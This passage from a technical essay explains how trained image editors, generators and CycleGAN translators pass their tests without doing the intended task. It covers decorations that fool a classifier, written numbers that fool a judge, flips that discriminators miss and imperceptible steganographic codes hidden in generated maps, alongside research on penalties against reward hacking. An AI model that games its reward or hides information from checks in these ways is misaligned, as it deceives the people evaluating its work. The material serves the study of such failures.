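
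| Test | Computation | Result the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | get(s) = blue | blue |
| PutGet, request "red" | put(s, red) = s + red; get(s + red) = red | red |
| GetPut | put(s, blue) = s | s |
| Undoability, request "red" | put(s, red) = s + red; put(s + red, blue) = s | s |
| PutPut, "red" then "green" | put(s + red, green) = s + green | put(s, green) = s + green |
| PutPut, "red" then "red" | put(s + red, red) = s + red | put(s, red) = s + red |

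Fan and colleagues say that decorations can satisfy the four basic tests. They do not check PutPut, but it follows from the two rules, because the second edit begins by removing whatever the first one added. The final picture therefore depends only on s and the last request. This holds for any number of colours.

No further equation of this type would help. Describe each picture by a pair (s, b), where s is the plain picture underneath and b is the colour that the reader reports. If b is the shape's own colour, there is no decoration. In this notation the decorating editor is

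put((s, a), b) = (s, b).

The intended editor was put((a, c), b) = (b, c), with c standing for everything but the colour. The decorating editor's formula is the same apart from the order of the entries. Both editors replace the reported colour and keep the other entry, but the entry the decorating editor keeps also includes the original colour. Because the formulas have the same form, any equation built only from get and put that follows from the intended editor's formula also follows from the decorating editor's, however many edits it contains.

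Feeding decorated pictures back into the tests as extra inputs doesn't help either. For example, get(s + red) is red and put(s + red, red) is s + red, so GetPut holds for the decorated picture. But if a person labelled that picture "blue", the reader would fail Classify. Without such labels, the designer needs a test that examines the edited picture itself, such as a discriminator that compares it with real ones.

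### Why the shortcut could be easy to learn

A decorating editor leaves the original square in place with its exact hue, saturation and brightness, so it doesn't have to store the original shade inside a recoloured shape. To undo the edit, it only has to paint a small patch of the background black again.

An editor that adds a small circle may also be penalised less when its edit is undone imperfectly. A leftover circle five pixels across covers about 20 of the 1,024 pixels, whereas a square 20 pixels wide restored in slightly the wrong colour is wrong in 400. Which error is larger overall depends on how wrong each pixel is.

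None of this shows that training will find the decoration. The network would have to learn to draw a circle, detect it and erase it, and recolouring may be simpler if its internal code already separates colour from position. An object added to a photograph also covers part of the background, which the editor can't restore without information about what was there.

A decoration is a kind of adversarial example, an input altered so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The alteration can be as visible as a red circle or too faint for a person to notice. Attackers often find faint alterations by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. Training an editor with PutGet uses the same calculation, so the editor can learn the same alterations even though nobody planned an attack. A faint pattern would also work for the editor because it obscures almost nothing in the image and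 the editor could subtract it later. Fan and colleagues mention that some image translators hide data imperceptibly in their output. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video generators, describes a similar effect that starts by accident. Too much randomness in sampling leaves noise in the picture, and the model that scores the picture may mistake the noise for fine texture.

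### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Trained image generators have fooled learned judges in much the same way. The judge, which serves as the reader, is often a vision-language model, a network that takes a picture and some text and outputs text. A generator that works from a written prompt has no original picture to preserve, so its training includes a rough counterpart of PutGet but nothing like GetPut or Undoability. It can therefore add things without having to remove them.

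An early case appears in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Black, Janner and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to match its prompts more closely. A vision-language model, LLaVA, briefly described each picture, and the reward measured how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. In their printed example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. They call this a typographic attack, but don't report how often it happened.

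The turtles differ from the red circle in that LLaVA had presumably seen pictures with writing in them before, and taking account of the writing is often right. So a judge can be fooled by familiar things, as long as it answers wrongly about some picture that the generator can make.

Black and colleagues trained the generator using only the judge's scores, with no information about how each pixel affected them, yet it still learned the trick. The researchers knew of no general way to prevent such exploitation. For each training method, they chose by hand the last saved version of the generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. In a separate run with a different judge, pictures for a prompt about four wolves in a park showed the first signs of trouble within 25,000 queries to the judge, when their score on an independent measure of aesthetic quality dropped. The researchers did not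 consider this severe.

### What more recent judges overlook

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps against several judges, including HPS, which predicts human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to assess whether a picture matches its prompt.

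Generators trained against the detector or ORM steadily improved on the reward they were trained on, but their scores for aesthetic quality and human preference fell. Training against HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that were less faithful to the prompt. Under every reward, including HPS and the detector combined, the generator drew impossible things, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

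To find out why the judges allowed this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but human annotators found visible faults in only one. A good judge should score the clean picture higher. ArtifactReward, in the last row, is a judge the researchers built to look for such faults.

| Judge | Clean picture scores higher | Tie | Faulty picture scores higher |
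|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. ORM gave both pictures the same score in 74% of the pairs, so a generator trained against it would usually lose no reward by drawing the faulty version. Sometimes the faulty version scored higher. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", ORM gave about 0.60 to the clean picture and 1.0, its highest score, to the faulty one.

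These results are evidence for two loopholes. A tie means the judge is insensitive to the fault, as the colour reader is to a flip. A decoration has to raise the score, and the detector and ORM scored the faulty picture higher in only 13 and 14 pairs respectively. The duplicated objects most resemble Fan and colleagues' red circle, but the comparison doesn't establish that the duplication increased the reward.

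Training against a flawed judge did not always make the pictures worse. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the results for realism. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, every trained generator scored higher than the untrained one. With the larger version, the realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.517 after training against the detector and to 0.475 after training against HPS, but rose to 0.580 with ORM. Adding ArtifactReward raised the score in all ten settings they tried. But GPT-4o is also a learned judge, and ArtifactReward scored the faulty picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a generator trained against ArtifactReward for long enough might learn to exploit its mistakes.

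A closer match to the turtles appeared three years later. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage generators to add garbled text that nobody requested. The paper adds a reward that checks each picture for this fault. A gradual drift towards photorealism is hard to detect in a single picture, so the paper compares the output with what the generator produced from the same prompt before post-training. Both checks target faults that the researchers already know about.

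Answers that look good but lack substance can fool judges of text in similar ways. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, counts an answer as reward hacking if it is written to look safe instead of to do the task correctly.

### When the judge can see the original

Developers now train image editors against learned judges too. *Uniworld-V2* (2025) describes a move from evaluating pictures with multimodal language models towards using the models' verdicts as a training reward. A judge of edited pictures has an advantage over a judge of generated ones because it can compare the result with the original.

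*CogniEdit* (2025) uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as its judge. The judge receives the original picture, the edited picture and the instruction. It scores how well the edit follows the instruction, whether the picture is coherent, how attractive it is, and how faithful it remains to the original in the regions that should not change. If an editor is told to turn a blue square red and instead adds a red circle beside it, the scores for instruction-following and faithfulness should fall. But the same model gives all the scores, so an addition it fails to detect may not lower any of them.

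Judges of edits can also face pictures unlike those they learned from. *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (2026), which deals with edits that draw on several reference pictures at once, criticises existing specialised judges for biases inherited from training data in which each example involved a single image. The colour reader has a similar problem when it learns from single shapes and then has to classify a pair. According to the paper, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before giving its verdict may start to rely on its own text and report things that are not in the picture, but without that reasoning it can't properly compare several references.

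*JarvisEvo* (2025), which presents a photo-editing agent, attributes reward hacking to judges that stay fixed while the editor keeps learning. It trains the agent's editor and evaluator together and reports that this reduces the problem. In the colour example, joint training instead allows the reader to accept the editor's decorations. The difference is in what the judge learns from. PutGet lowers the reader's loss whenever the reader accepts the editor's output, so a judge that learns alongside the editor needs some other source of correction to detect when the editor is exploiting it.

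## Does a discriminator force the edits to be real ones?

The decorating editor passes because only the reader network grades edited pictures, and the reader never learned to handle two shapes. Fan and colleagues therefore propose adding a discriminator, a network that takes a picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "real" and 0 means "made by the editor". The discriminator learns alongside the editor, but accepting the editor's output doesn't lower the discriminator's loss. The training program tracks where each picture came from, so it can supply correct labels without anyone looking at the pictures.

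### Three more tests

With dsc for the discriminator, the added tests are:

| Test | Equation | Network that it trains |
|---|---|---|
| True | dsc(d) = 1 | discriminator |
| Fake | dsc(put(d, a)) = 0 | discriminator |
| Fool | dsc(put(d, a)) = 1 | editor |

Two networks trained against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN's generator usually starts from random noise, but this one starts from a picture and a request.

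A designer can write the earlier tests as equations because they relate the networks' outputs to labels, requests or other pictures. It is harder to write an equation for whether a picture looks like something from the training data. A short program could check for a single shape on a black background, but nobody can write an equation that picks out photographs of faces. Fan and colleagues say that no algebraic laws describe arbitrary data distributions, so they use a GAN as a general method.

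The new tests can't all reach zero loss, because Fake and Fool require opposite answers for the same picture. So the earlier argument, that zero total loss makes every equation true, no longer applies. Fan and colleagues replace it with a weaker standard: the editor must satisfy every test that doesn't involve the discriminator, and no other editor may do better against its own worst-case discriminator. They also assume the losses are chosen so that an editor does best on Fool exactly when its outputs have the same distribution as the data.

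### What the best discriminator would return

Let p_data(x) be the probability of picture x in the data, and p_edit(x) the probability that the editor produces x from a random original and a random request. If the discriminator returns y for x, and True and Fake have equal weight, its expected squared error on x is

p_data(x) · (1 − y)² + p_edit(x) · y².

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives the best answer:

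y = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_edit(x)).

The logarithmic loss that is more common in GANs gives the same formula.

A blue square with a red circle beside it never occurs in the data, so p_data is 0 and the best discriminator returns 0. This is the worst possible score on Fool, so an ideal discriminator catches the decorating editor. If the edits have the same distribution as the data, the two probabilities are equal and the discriminator returns 1/2 for every picture. It returns 1/3 for a picture that the editor makes twice as often as it occurs in the data.

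With an honest editor, the best discriminator returns 1/2 for every picture only if colour is independent of everything else in the picture and the requests have the same proportions as the colours in the data. Suppose 80% of the shapes are red, 10% green and 10% blue, but the designer requests each colour equally often. An honest editor then makes a third of its pictures blue, and the best discriminator returns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.333), or about 0.23, for each blue picture. The designer can correct this by requesting colours in the same proportions as the data.

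A trained discriminator only approximates the formula. It should detect a red circle easily, but it may take longer to detect a faint pattern spread over the picture.

### A flip that is just as likely

Even an ideal discriminator can't detect a vertical flip. In the 32-pixel pictures, positions run from 5 to 27. Flipping the picture moves a shape from height y to height 32 − y, so 5 becomes 27 and every shape stays within the range. Fan and colleagues list no rotation among the attributes, so an ellipse or rectangle presumably looks the same upside down. If the position refers to the shape's centre and every position is equally likely, the flipped picture is as probable as the original. The best discriminator then returns 1/2 for both, and an editor that flips pictures scores as well on Fool as one that makes real edits.

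Triangles may be different. The paper doesn't say how it draws them, but if they always point up, the data never contains one that points down. The best discriminator returns 0 for such a triangle, so any editor that flips triangles is detectable. But an editor could flip only ellipses and rectangles, recolour triangles correctly and still pass PutPut, just as it could with flips that depend on a shape's width. It could also move a triangle from height y to height 32 − y without turning it over, which gives another ordinary picture.

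How much a discriminator can detect therefore depends on how asymmetric the data are. It would easily detect an upside-down face, because photographs of faces are nearly always upright. It would be less likely to detect a face mirrored left to right, unless the picture contained writing.

In the earlier notation, the editor turns (a, c) into (b, g_ab(c)), where c is everything but the colour. If c is independent of the colour and g_ab leaves its distribution unchanged, the edited pictures have the same distribution as honest edits. The discriminator has nothing to detect, even if g_ab changes every individual picture. (Work on translators trained with round trips turns this observation into a theorem.)

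The discriminator misses these changes because it receives only the edited picture. If it also received the original, it could learn that a triangle at the top should stay at the top. But such a discriminator needs real originals paired with their correct translations, as Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) explain in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, and the colour data contain no such pairs.

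### When an honest edit looks fake

Matching the data can also penalise the right edit. Suppose the data contain only red circles and blue squares, in equal numbers, and the designer requests red and blue equally often. One editor changes only the colour. Another also changes the shape, so that a red circle becomes a blue square. The table shows how often each editor produces each kind of picture, followed by the best discriminator's output.

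| Picture | Share of data | Colour-only editor | Editor that also changes the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1/2 | 1/4, answer 2/3 | 1/2, answer 1/2 |
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/4, answer 2/3 | 1/2, answer 1/2 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1/4, answer 0 | never made |
| Red square | 0 | 1/4, answer 0 | never made |

Half of the honest editor's pictures look completely fake. If the shape change is reversible, the shape-changing editor satisfies PutGet, GetPut, Undoability and PutPut just as well as the honest one, so only Fool separates them, and it favours the wrong editor. Adjusting the weights can't reverse this, because the shape-changing editor does no worse on the other tests.

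The correlation needn't be perfect. If 90% of red shapes are circles and 90% of blue shapes are squares, the colour-only editor still makes all four combinations equally often. Blue circles make up 5% of the data and 25% of the edits, so the best discriminator returns 1/6 for them.

It is debatable whether the shape-changing editor is wrong. Fan and colleagues require the ideal editor's complement to be independent of the colour. In these data shape isn't independent of colour, so their ideal editor changes both. Someone who wanted a blue circle would call the shape change a mistake, but the labels don't show whether "red" names a colour or a shape.

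### Tumours added and removed

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this failure by training networks to translate one type of MRI brain scan, Flair, into another type, T1, of the same brain. They used 1,700 synthetic image slices, half with tumours and half without, and set aside 300 for testing. A correct translation shows a tumour if and only if the original does.

They compared three training methods: CycleGAN, a GAN whose discriminator also sees the original, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the correct T1 image, known as L1 loss. For each method they trained eleven models, varying the share of tumour images in the T1 training data from 0% to 100%. For CycleGAN, they always kept the share in the Flair data at half, so it usually differed from the share in the T1 data. The other two methods need matched pairs, so the share was always the same in both sets.

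The more tumours CycleGAN's T1 training images contained, the more tumours appeared in its translations of the test images. It removed tumours when all the T1 training images were healthy, and added tumours to images of healthy brains when all the T1 training images had them. Its round-trip check didn't prevent these changes.

The GAN that received the original gave more stable diagnoses, but its pixel errors still varied with the tumour share. L1 loss was the least biased. It failed mainly when the network trained on images without tumours and then had to translate images with them. When trained only on images with tumours, the network could still translate healthy brains, perhaps because every tumour image also contains healthy tissue.

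A classifier with 80% accuracy counted the tumours in the translations, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the test set also contained the correct T1 images, which allowed a separate check of pixel error. The example images also show tumours growing or vanishing. Cohen and colleagues chose extreme mixtures to make the effect obvious and call their main illustration a caricature. They advised against using such translations for diagnosis, but not against using them as extra training data for other models.

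A later review of GANs in cancer imaging, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), repeats the warning and suggests that the discriminator may learn to detect features, such as tumours, that are more common in one set of images. It proposes an additional loss that checks regions of the translated image where annotations show which features the network must preserve. This would help only with features that someone has annotated.

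### What adversarial training costs

Fan and colleagues recommend the basic tests in practice, even though they proposed the stronger set. Their informal observation about unstable training applies to both the discriminator and PutPut, because each gives the editor a target that changes during training. As the discriminator improves, the editor must change how it fools it, which in turn changes the pictures the discriminator must detect. Fan and colleagues suggest that training may then circle around a solution, behave chaotically or depend heavily on its starting point.

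A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the editor has a single parameter x and the discriminator a single parameter y. The editor tries to lower the product xy, and the discriminator tries to raise it. The balance point is x = y = 0. In a step of size η, the editor moves to x − ηy and the discriminator to y + ηx. The squared distance from the balance point becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

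The two networks move a little further from the balance point at every step, although each is doing exactly what its own loss demands.

None of the experiments in the paper's appendix includes the discriminator. The losses listed for coloured shapes, digits and faces leave out True, Fake and Fool, and the text experiments list no discriminator either. The abstract presents the lack of adversarial training as an advantage. The claim that a discriminator blocks decorations therefore rests on the ideal formula rather than on results from a trained editor.

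### Staying close to a trusted policy

Researchers use discriminators in a similar way in reinforcement learning, where a network learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by maximising a reward. This reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy seems reasonable because it correlates with the true reward in familiar situations, and that reward hacking takes the policy into situations where the correlation fails.

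One example is a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few of the cars. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, high average speed and short journeys are correlated. A policy trained only on speed learned to stop a car on the slip road, which blocked the cars behind it and let the motorway traffic flow freely. Human drivers rarely stop there indefinitely, so a penalty for unusual situations would discourage this behaviour.

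To apply such a penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues choose a trusted base policy and compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Let ρ be the new policy's frequency for a state and action divided by the base policy's. They maximise

(proxy reward) − λ · √χ², where χ² is the new policy's average of ρ − 1,

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can usually calculate ρ directly, so a discriminator learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. If y is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the base policy, then ρ = (1 − y)/y. This is the earlier formula rearranged. An estimate of 1/2 gives ρ = 1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives ρ = 9.

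Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. If the proxy and true reward have correlation r under the base policy, the bound is

(1/r) · (improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy. For example, let r be 0.8 and let the proxy reward improve by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the one it started from.

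Penalising only differences in actions is easier, and developers commonly do this when training language models from human feedback, but it may not be enough. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

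| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training with the penalty on states and actions beat the base policy in all four simulators, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only a small part of what training on the true reward did.

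These results are for the best strength, chosen by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. In the glucose simulator, a strength of 0.01 gave −47.5, but 0.0005 gave −164.0 and 0.05 gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also limited the discriminator's contribution to the reward, and training crashed when they removed the limit. They tested a language model too, but calculated that penalty directly from the model's probabilities, without a discriminator.

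The flip has no direct counterpart here, because if the true reward depends only on states and actions, a policy that visits them exactly as often as the base policy earns the same true reward. An edit's quality depends on both the original picture and the result, but the picture discriminator receives only the result. For an editor to get the same protection, the state would have to include the original picture and the request, the action would be the edited picture, and the base policy would be a trusted editor. Such a discriminator would detect flips, but a designer who already had a trusted editor would have little need to train another.

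The bound also doesn't cover a policy that enters states the base policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the true reward in those states could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. They consider the original method's worst-case guarantee weak and instead train against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. Their version penalises only the part of the departure from the base policy that isn't explained by pursuing a higher proxy reward. It gave better worst-case returns in five environments, although it was built to maximise worst-case return.

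Staying close to a trusted policy may also rule out better ones, much as the picture discriminator rejects a genuine blue circle. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this trade-off by screening experience instead. Before learning from a surprising reward, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without that experience, and rejects the experience if, by its current estimates, learning from it would make things worse. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs no trusted policy, but it needs initial experience free of hacking, which the researchers obtained in the grid worlds by removing the opportunity to cheat.

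*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit for language models rewarded by automatic checkers. Suppose a checker accepts two answers, only one of which is correct. The training record would be the same whichever answer was correct, so an update that suppresses the wrong answer in one case would suppress the right answer in the other. A penalty for departing from an earlier policy uses only the policy and the checker, so it can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The bound in *Correlated Proxies* is consistent with this because it assumes a correlation with the true reward that can't be confirmed from the training record.

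## What did image translators trained on round-trip tests learn?

A discriminator that receives only the edited picture can't detect a reversible change that leaves the overall distribution of pictures the same. Research on CycleGAN shows how many such changes there are and which of them trained networks make. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for tasks such as turning horses into zebras or aerial photographs into maps without matched training pairs.

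### Two translators and a cycle test

Call the two sets X and Y. One translator, G, turns pictures from X into pictures that should belong to Y, and a second translator, F, goes the other way. Each set has its own discriminator. D_Y compares G's output with real pictures from Y, and D_X does the same for F and X. The adversarial loss for G is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y [ log D_Y(y) ] + E_x [ log(1 − D_Y(G(x))) ].

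The discriminator tries to raise this number and the translator tries to lower it. The loss for F has the same form.

These losses push G's outputs, taken together, towards the distribution of Y, but they don't determine which output belongs to which input. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a large enough network could match the inputs with target pictures in any random order and still get the distribution right. They therefore add the cycle test, which requires a round trip to return the original picture:

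L_cyc(G, F) = E_x | F(G(x)) − x | + E_y | G(F(y)) − y |,

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The full objective is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ · L_cyc(G, F), with λ = 10.

Training used squared errors instead of the logarithms, which made it more stable. If we treat whether an image is in X or Y as a two-valued attribute, the cycle test is the same as Undoability.

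Zhu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training translators on street photographs and label maps, which colour each pixel by what it shows, such as road, car or tree. The dataset pairs each photograph with its correct map, so they could check the results against the correct maps.

| Training for photograph → label map | Correct pixels | Average overlap with the correct regions |
|---|---|---|
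| Cycle test alone | 10% | 0.02 |
| Discriminators alone | 53% | 0.07 |
| Both (CycleGAN) | 58% | 0.16 |
| Matched pairs (a different method, pix2pix) | 85% | 0.32 |

With discriminators alone, the translator produced the same label map for every photograph. It still got 53% of the pixels right, presumably because most street scenes have a similar layout. The cycle test rules out using one map for every photograph, since nobody could recover two different photographs from the same map.

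A random matching between two sets of images passes the cycle test as long as the reverse translator, F, undoes it. Zhu and colleagues saw a mild case of this when CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. They thought fixing this might require some labelled data.

### One perfect solution gives many

*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) works out which pairs of translators get a perfect score. It replaces the discriminators with an exact measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero only if they are the same. A pair (G, F) then has zero loss if G turns the distribution of X into that of Y, F turns the distribution of Y into that of X, and both round trips return the original picture.

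Let φ be a distribution-preserving map on X, meaning a reversible map that may move every individual picture but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. If (G, F) is perfect, then so is the pair

( G∘φ, φ⁻¹∘F ),

in which the first translator applies φ before G, and the second applies F and then undoes φ. The proof checks each requirement in turn:

- φ leaves the distribution of X as it was, and G then turns it into that of Y.
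- F turns the distribution of Y into that of X, and φ⁻¹ leaves that unchanged.
- Starting from x, the round trip gives φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.
- Starting from y, it gives G(φ(φ⁻¹(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y.

The new pair also differs from the old one unless φ does nothing. If G∘φ were the same as G, applying F to both would give φ(x) = x.

Conversely, any two perfect pairs differ by exactly one such map. Let (G, F) and (G′, F′) both be perfect, and let φ = F∘G′. G′ turns the distribution of X into that of Y and F turns it back, so φ preserves the distribution of X. Then G∘φ = G∘F∘G′ = G′, because G∘F is the identity on Y. The inverse of φ is F′∘G, so φ⁻¹∘F = F′∘G∘F = F′. φ is the only such map, because applying F to both sides of G∘φ = G′ gives φ = F∘G′.

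If one perfect pair of translators exists, there are therefore exactly as many perfect pairs as there are ways to rearrange X without changing its distribution. Suppose that X contains three equally likely photographs and Y three equally likely maps. The photographs can be rearranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so six pairs of translators get a perfect score, and at most one of them gives every photograph the right map.

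For an attribute with two values, the basic tests allow an editor to make any extra change that it undoes on the way back. The theorem shows that the two discriminators exclude only the changes that alter the distribution.

### When such maps exist

A perfect solution is unique only if the only map that preserves X's distribution is the one that does nothing. Moriakov and colleagues show that this is rare. They consider distributions with a continuous part, individual items that each have positive probability, or both, which covers most distributions that arise in practice. Another such map exists if the distribution has any continuous part, or if two individual items are equally likely.

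The continuous part of a distribution behaves like an interval from 0 to c. Reversing the interval, so that t becomes c − t, preserves the distribution, and so does swapping two equally likely items. Only a set of items whose probabilities all differ, such as {red with probability 0.5, green with 0.3, blue with 0.2}, has no map that rearranges it and preserves the distribution. Real pictures always have such maps because they vary continuously in lighting and the size of objects.

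This argument shows that such maps exist, but they might scramble pictures too erratically for any network to learn. Moriakov and colleagues therefore look for smooth maps. Suppose a reversible image generator can produce the pictures in X from lists of independent, normally distributed numbers. The distribution of these lists is the same in every direction, so rotating the lists preserves it, and every rotation gives a smooth map on the pictures. With two numbers, a quarter turn takes (a, b) to (−b, a). If a controls the brightness of a shape and b its size, the map turns bright shapes into large ones. Moriakov and colleagues argue that assuming such a generator seems reasonable for natural images, because reversible generators such as Glow can already produce them well.

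### What the identity loss adds

Zhu and colleagues met a distribution-preserving change when they translated Monet's paintings into photographs. CycleGAN often turned a daytime scene into a photograph of a sunset, which their losses may accept as readily as a daytime one. To keep the colours, they added the identity loss,

E_y | G(y) − y | + E_x | F(x) − x |,

which is CycleGAN's counterpart of GetPut. In their examples it preserved the colours of the paintings.

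If the two sets have no pictures in common, an ideal translator could satisfy this loss by leaving pictures from its target set unchanged, and still change the colours of all the others. The flip editor satisfies GetPut in much the same way. The loss probably worked on the paintings because the network couldn't treat the two sets so differently.

Moriakov and colleagues analyse a stricter version, α · ( E_x | G(x) − x | + E_y | F(y) − y | ), in which each translator pays for every change to its own input. They prove that

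L_ext(G∘φ, φ⁻¹∘F) ≤ max(C, 1) · L_ext(G, F) + 2α · E_x | φ(x) − x |,

where L_ext is the CycleGAN loss plus this identity loss, and C limits how far φ⁻¹ can stretch the distance between two pictures. A left-to-right flip only rearranges pixels, so C is 1. If α is 10 and the average difference between a picture and its mirror image is 0.05, introducing the flip adds at most 1 to the loss.

A change that alters an image only slightly therefore adds little to the loss, even if it matters a lot to the user. Brain scans are nearly symmetrical, so mirroring one leaves most pixels nearly unchanged, but it moves a tumour to the other side of the head.

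Increasing α also penalises the correct translator, because it too has to change the picture. When the two sets look very different, as with two types of medical scan, this penalty is large, so designers have to keep α small. The correct translator's own identity loss may also be far larger than the amount that φ adds. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN for critical tasks such as medical imaging when the sets differ substantially.

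### Digits that changed places

To see whether networks learn such maps, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate between two domains, X and Y, that were both the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. At each step they drew a separate random batch for each domain. The natural translation is to leave every digit unchanged. They then used a separately trained classifier to compare each input digit with its translation.

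The translators tended to learn a fixed rearrangement of the ten digits instead of leaving each one unchanged, often with pairs that swapped places, such as 2 and 6. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that the network encodes the digit's identity separately from the handwriting style. If so, and if all ten digits are equally common, any of the 3,628,800 possible rearrangements preserves the distribution.

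Their second experiment used two types of brain scan, T1 and Flair. The researchers assumed that flipping a scan horizontally would preserve the distribution, and they trained four models with different weights on the identity loss. They then flipped the outputs themselves and measured how the test loss changed. They also compared the outputs with the correct scans by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for which higher is better. These are the results, with PSNR for T1 → Flair:

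| Identity weight | Loss | Loss after flipping | PSNR | PSNR after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, flipping raised the loss by only about a fifth. The 8.4 dB drop in PSNR means the squared pixel error became roughly seven times as large. With the identity loss, flipping raised the loss by much more, but increasing the identity loss's weight did not reliably improve the translations.

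The scan experiment shows that the loss hardly distinguishes a flipped translation from a correct one, but not that training leads to flips, because these translators had not learned to flip anything. The two experiments used different networks, which may explain their different results. The scan translators had connections that carry detail directly from input to output, which makes it easy to keep everything in place. The digit translators had no such connections and had to rebuild each picture from a compact code. Moriakov and colleagues think the architecture strongly influences how often CycleGAN goes wrong, since the loss doesn't prevent it.

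### Roof details that the map doesn't show

The theorem assumes that a perfect solution exists. There is no sensible one for aerial photographs and maps, because photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree correspond to the same map. An ordinary map leaves out these details, so a translator can't restore them when it turns the map back into a photograph.

Yet Zhu and colleagues noticed that photographs converted to maps and back often came out close to the originals, even when the network had not trained on them. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found out how in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained CycleGAN for 500 passes through about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof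 as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the same dots in the same places. They saw similar recovery with nearly every photograph, and in other datasets.

They ran several tests to find where the translator stored the details:

- **Contrast.** They amplified small local differences in brightness. The generated map turned out to contain a fine pattern, even in areas that looked empty, which a real map treated in the same way lacked.
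- **Noise.** They added random noise to the generated map before translating it back. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as noise could. Noise that varied smoothly across the picture had little effect, so most of the information was in faint, fine detail and not in the visible map.
- **Compression.** Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
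- **Added trees.** They pasted a tree onto a grass field in two different places, giving two edited photographs, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a reconstruction with both trees. Adding one of them to an entirely different map didn't always produce a tree.

The test with the trees shows that the pattern is an organised code. The translator that reads it can combine separate pieces, but the meaning of each piece depends partly on the surrounding map.

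### A translator that attacks its partner

The pattern works like an adversarial example. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y, then adjusted y by gradient descent to minimise | F(y) − x* |, where F is the map-to-photograph translator. For almost any map, a change too faint to see was enough to make F produce the chosen photograph.

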